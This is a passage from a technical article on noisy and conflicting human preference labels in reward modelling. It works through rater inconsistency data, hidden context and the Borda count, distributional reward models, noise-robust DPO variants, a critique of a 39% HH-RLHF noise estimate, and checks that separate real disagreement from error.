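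In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers expected different scores for four of the pairs. For example, a question about the "personal details" a school records on its pupils scored 51 on average, while one about how it records grades scored 28. Of the 240 differences, about 106 were in the expected direction, about 82 were between prompts the researchers considered equivalent, and 31 were in the wrong direction. The last two groups total 113, or 17% of all observations, which is about half the headline rate.

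Some of the remaining differences are large. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the first wording also had a higher average score (80 compared with 65), so annotators may have seen a real difference between prompts that the researchers treated as equivalent.

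The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored the same answer twice, with the same prompt and AI model. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four groups.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion to report | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
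| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot, so it depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

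The 44 cases cannot show how common any of these problems is, because the researchers selected them for having conflicting scores. The researchers also grouped the cases by their own interpretation, based partly on the type of content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it is not surprising that they classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. A rater might also think the greeting was fine every time but use the scale differently, giving 50 for "nothing special" and 100 for "nothing wrong". Comparing two answers avoids that problem, so inconsistent scores may overstate how inconsistent comparisons are.

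Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators raised the average ratings and, for 18.6% of prompts, changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. If annotators' mistakes were random and balanced, removing the most inconsistent annotators would not shift the ratings in one direction.

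This does not show that the new verdicts are better. The measure of inconsistency is how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, compared with a random baseline for that person. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will vary more than someone who rates every privacy question between 90 and 100, and the baseline may correct for only part of this difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

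### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the person is, what instructions they followed and even momentary slips, so it covers more than the features a team could record.

In the paper's main example, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms students who need the money.

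The same thing can happen with the 60/40 pair. Suppose people choose whichever answer benefits them more:

| Group | Share of people | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4 |

A Bradley-Terry model ranks A first because 60% of people choose it, although B has a far higher average benefit. None of the 100 labels is wrong. If the reward model received each person's group as an input, the assistant could give A to the 60% who prefer it and B to the other 40%, for an average gain of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6.

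More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the ranking. If the second group gained only 1 from B instead of 10, everyone would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average benefit (0.6 compared with 0.4). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds independent variation with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer. This assumption may be reasonable for random slips, but it fails when one group needs a particular kind of answer.

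Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. The Borda count follows the majority when A and B are the only answers, but may not when there are three.

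Suppose a third answer, C, is worse than B for everyone. The 60 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

- A beats B and C 60% of the time each, for an average of 0.6.
- B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7.
- C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, for an average of 0.2.

The reward model now ranks B above A, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of people still prefer A to B. Its ranking depends partly on which other answers the developer happened to include.

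The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 people falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4 and A comes first again. An annotator who cares about the result could therefore influence the model with labels that look like honest disagreement.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a person prefers A is

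Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list. A wide range suggests that something missing from the input affects how people judge the answer.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Half of its labels record which answer was more helpful, and the other half which was more harmless. Combining the halves without recording which instruction the labelers followed creates hidden context. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around an AI system's safety training. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

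| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

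The cautious versions rank each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted range (the 1st percentile), which penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other. Both distributional models did worse than the standard one until the researchers applied this rule. The test measured only how reward models score prepared answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

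The predicted ranges did help detect missing context. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that the answers explain. For the version with means and standard deviations, it was 0.89 on the helpful labels and 0.77 on the harmless ones, but only 0.53 on the combined set. A low value does not show what context is missing. In HH-RLHF that context is already known, so it is simpler to add the instruction to the input or train two reward models. Distributional learning is more useful when nobody recorded the context.

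The 60/40 split is not enough for even a distributional model to estimate how much people gain. If A's mean is 0.25 higher than B's and the combined standard deviation is 1, the chance of choosing A is 60%. The chance is the same if A's mean is 2.5 higher and the combined standard deviation is 10. The model would still rank A above B on average in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues' model accounts for how strongly people prefer an answer. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Significant preferences in both directions therefore suggest a wide range of scores. Using preference strength raised the AUC for finding contested pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the full distribution of the five HelpSteer2 scores reached 0.65. The models were about as accurate as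 standard ones at predicting which answer people preferred.

An AUC of 0.65 is high enough to help choose which pairs need more labels, but too low to decide automatically which disagreements are genuine. Strength labels would also help in the worked case, because the second group could mark B as much better. But a scale that stops at 5 may not capture the difference between a useful answer and one that changes whether someone can afford college.

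### Treating conflicts as flipped labels

Other methods assume that a conflicting label is often the reverse of what the person really preferred. Many of them modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, assumes that people first choose according to their true preference and that distractions or tampering then flip some of the labels. It uses the noise formula from the first section, with the same chance of a flip, ε, in both directions, but lets ε differ between pairs. It estimates ε from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is to the model, and how far apart the model scores them. When ε is 0.5, the pair has no effect on training, and when ε is higher, the model trains on the opposite of the recorded choice.

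Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences produced by an AI model, using Pythia-1B, a small language model. With 40% of the training labels flipped, FA-DPO predicted the original preference for 70.8% of test pairs, compared with 54.1% for the best competing method and 51.9% for ordinary DPO. With no added flips, FA-DPO scored 73.1% and DPO 68.2%. The researchers chose which labels to flip using a formula based on features of the answers, including length, so the flips followed a pattern that FA-DPO could partly learn.

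Real disagreement can follow a similar pattern. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples, and FA-DPO also uses it to predict flips. Suppose the 60/40 split arises because some people prefer long answers and others prefer short ones, but the method estimates that 30% of such labels are flipped. The corrected preference for A is then (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75, and A's lead in log-odds grows from 0.41 to 1.10. The correction would make the model favor A more strongly on pairs where people really disagree.

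Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility, that neither answer is clearly better. They describe an earlier method, RE-PO, as estimating how likely each label is to be right or reversed and weighting the two directions accordingly. PLC-DPO divides each label's weight between "clean", "flip" and "tie" by comparing the model's current preference for the chosen answer with the average over recent training pairs. A preference well above average counts as evidence for "clean", and one well below as evidence for "flip".

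Cho and colleagues compared the trained models' answers with those of ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. On average, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons, the next-best method 55.5% and RE-PO 49.2%. When the researchers replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally good answers, PLC-DPO won 68.5% and RE-PO 51.6%. Allowing for ties therefore seems to help when the training data contain ties.

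PLC-DPO responded much less to human disagreement. On MultiPref, the average "tie" weight was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators all agreed, 0.090 for pairs on which they diverged and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties. This may be because the "tie" weight is based on closeness to the average preference rather than to zero. If the model usually favours the recorded choice, an evenly matched pair will be below average and look partly flipped.

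The "flip" weight is not an estimate of the error rate. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels, the method gave "flip" 26.5% of the total weight. Some of the excess may come from mistakes already in the data, but they warn against using the weights to audit the data.

Better win rates also do not prove that the reversed labels were wrong. A reward model judged most of Cho and colleagues' comparisons, and standard reward models tend to strongly favour one response even when people disagree. If the reward model favours the responses most people prefer, a method can raise its win rate by suppressing minority preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, also favoured PLC-DPO in a smaller check, but this is only one model's judgement.

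The methods would treat the 60/40 pair quite differently:

| Method | How it explains the 40 choices of B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Chance variation around one set of scores | A leads by 0.41 |
| FA-DPO, if it estimates 30% flips | Mostly flipped labels | A leads by 1.10 |
| Distributional model | A range of benefits | A has the higher mean, with a warning if the predicted range is wide |
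| Reward model with the person's group as an input | Different needs | A for the first group, B for the second |

### Is 39% of HH-RLHF noise?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report an estimated noise rate of 39% for HH-RLHF. This is the share of samples (125,334 of 321,600) that they flagged using cleanlab, the confident learning package, so it counts suspicious labels, not confirmed errors. Its similarity to the 39% of MultiPref pairs that diverge is a coincidence.

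Pan and colleagues' reward model scores one answer at a time, while HH-RLHF records which of two answers a person preferred. A natural conversion would label each preferred answer "good" and each rejected answer "bad". If they did this, the input would lack the rival answer, which decided the label. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. B is then "bad" when its rival is A and "good" when its rival is C, so the same input has contradictory labels even though the person was consistent.

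Correct labels can look noisy when a model sees each answer without the rival it was compared with. Suppose answer quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two answers in each pair are independent, and people always choose the better one, which is then labeled "good". An answer of quality q beats a random rival with probability q, so a perfect model that sees only that answer gives "good" a probability of q. The model's top prediction differs from the label 25% of the time, even though every label is correct.

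Confident learning would also report errors. The average self-confidence is 2/3 for both labels, so the count matrix marks "bad" answers with q above 2/3 and "good" answers with q below 1/3. These are 11% of the records, and calibration raises the estimated error rate to 17%. If the two answers in each pair were closer in quality, a single answer would reveal less about its label, and if they were nearly equal, the top prediction would be wrong almost half the time.

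The other datasets Pan and colleagues checked fit this explanation. The estimated noise rate was 47.8% for SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but 1.4% to 6.1% for three datasets that rate each answer directly. HH-RLHF also combines the helpful and harmless instructions, so a useful but harmful answer could be labeled "good" under one and "bad" under the other.

HH-RLHF may still contain many wrong labels. In Min and colleagues' audit with influence functions, reviewers judged 13 of 100 randomly chosen preference labels to be wrong. To better estimate the error rate in HH-RLHF, a team could run the detector on complete pairs, including the instruction, and have people check random samples of the flagged and unflagged labels.

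Pan and colleagues tested their training method by planting errors in the three datasets with low estimated noise, so the problem with the 39% figure does not invalidate the method. But the method uses cleanlab's estimate to decide how much data to ignore. If applied to HH-RLHF, it would leave out about 39% of the samples, many of which could be correct.

### Checks that can tell the cases apart

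All three populations in the table would produce the 60/40 split. The most informative first check is to show people the same pair again, once they have had time to forget their first choice. Suppose person i has a probability p_i of choosing A. The chance that two different people disagree, minus the average chance that one person gives two different answers, equals twice the variance of p_i across people, so this gap measures how much people really differ.

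| Population | Two different people disagree | One person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| 62.5% prefer A and 37.5% prefer B, but everyone slips 10% of the time | 48% | 18% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |

If people rarely change their choices when they label the same pair again, the team should look for differences in taste, needs or interpretation. If they change their choices as often as two different people disagree, a model of separate groups has nothing stable to learn. The team cannot tell from repeats alone whether such people are careless or find the two responses equally good, but it can check by including some pairs with an obvious winner. People who choose consistently on those pairs but not on the repeated pair probably have no firm preference.

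A second check changes details that should not matter, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the question. If many people change their preference when the answers are swapped, the order is affecting the labels, and the team should randomise it. Some test pairs should also differ in a way that does matter, so that a person who gives everything the same score does not look reliable.

Consistency checks cannot detect when annotators understand a question differently, because each annotator may give the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Asking annotators which standard they used, or having them rate the two qualities separately, can reveal the difference. The remedy is a clearer question or a separate score for each quality.

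The third check adds context, as in the earlier test for missing features. In the college example, the same annotators could judge the answers once for a student whose family can easily pay and once for one whose family cannot. If they agree in each case, the reward model needs the student's situation as an input.

This remedy works only if the assistant can learn the relevant fact when someone uses it. It could ask whether the student needs financial aid, or how much detail the user wants. The developer must then ensure that the evaluation does not penalise such questions. Zhang and colleagues found six unclear prompts among the most divisive in one benchmark for which a model had asked for clarification. The AI judge ranked that response below its rival in five of the six cases.

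Context will not settle every disagreement about safety. If annotators know who is asking and why but still disagree about whether the assistant should answer, the developer has to choose a policy. The label should then record whether an answer follows that policy, and annotators' preferences should be stored separately.

| Result of the checks | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People change their own answers, even on obvious pairs | Carelessness or a confusing task | Fix the task and collect new labels |
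| People change their own answers only on close pairs | No firm preference | Record a tie or give the pair less weight |
| Choices change with order or wording | The way the question is asked | Randomise the order and revise the question |
| Choices are stable, and people agree once they know the context | Missing feature | Add the context to the input |
| Choices are stable, and people still disagree with the context | Taste or values | Let users choose, or set a policy where safety requires one |

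A team can estimate how often annotators change their choices without repeating every comparison. If about 20% of choices change on a second showing, 500 repeats spread over many annotators and pairs would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points.
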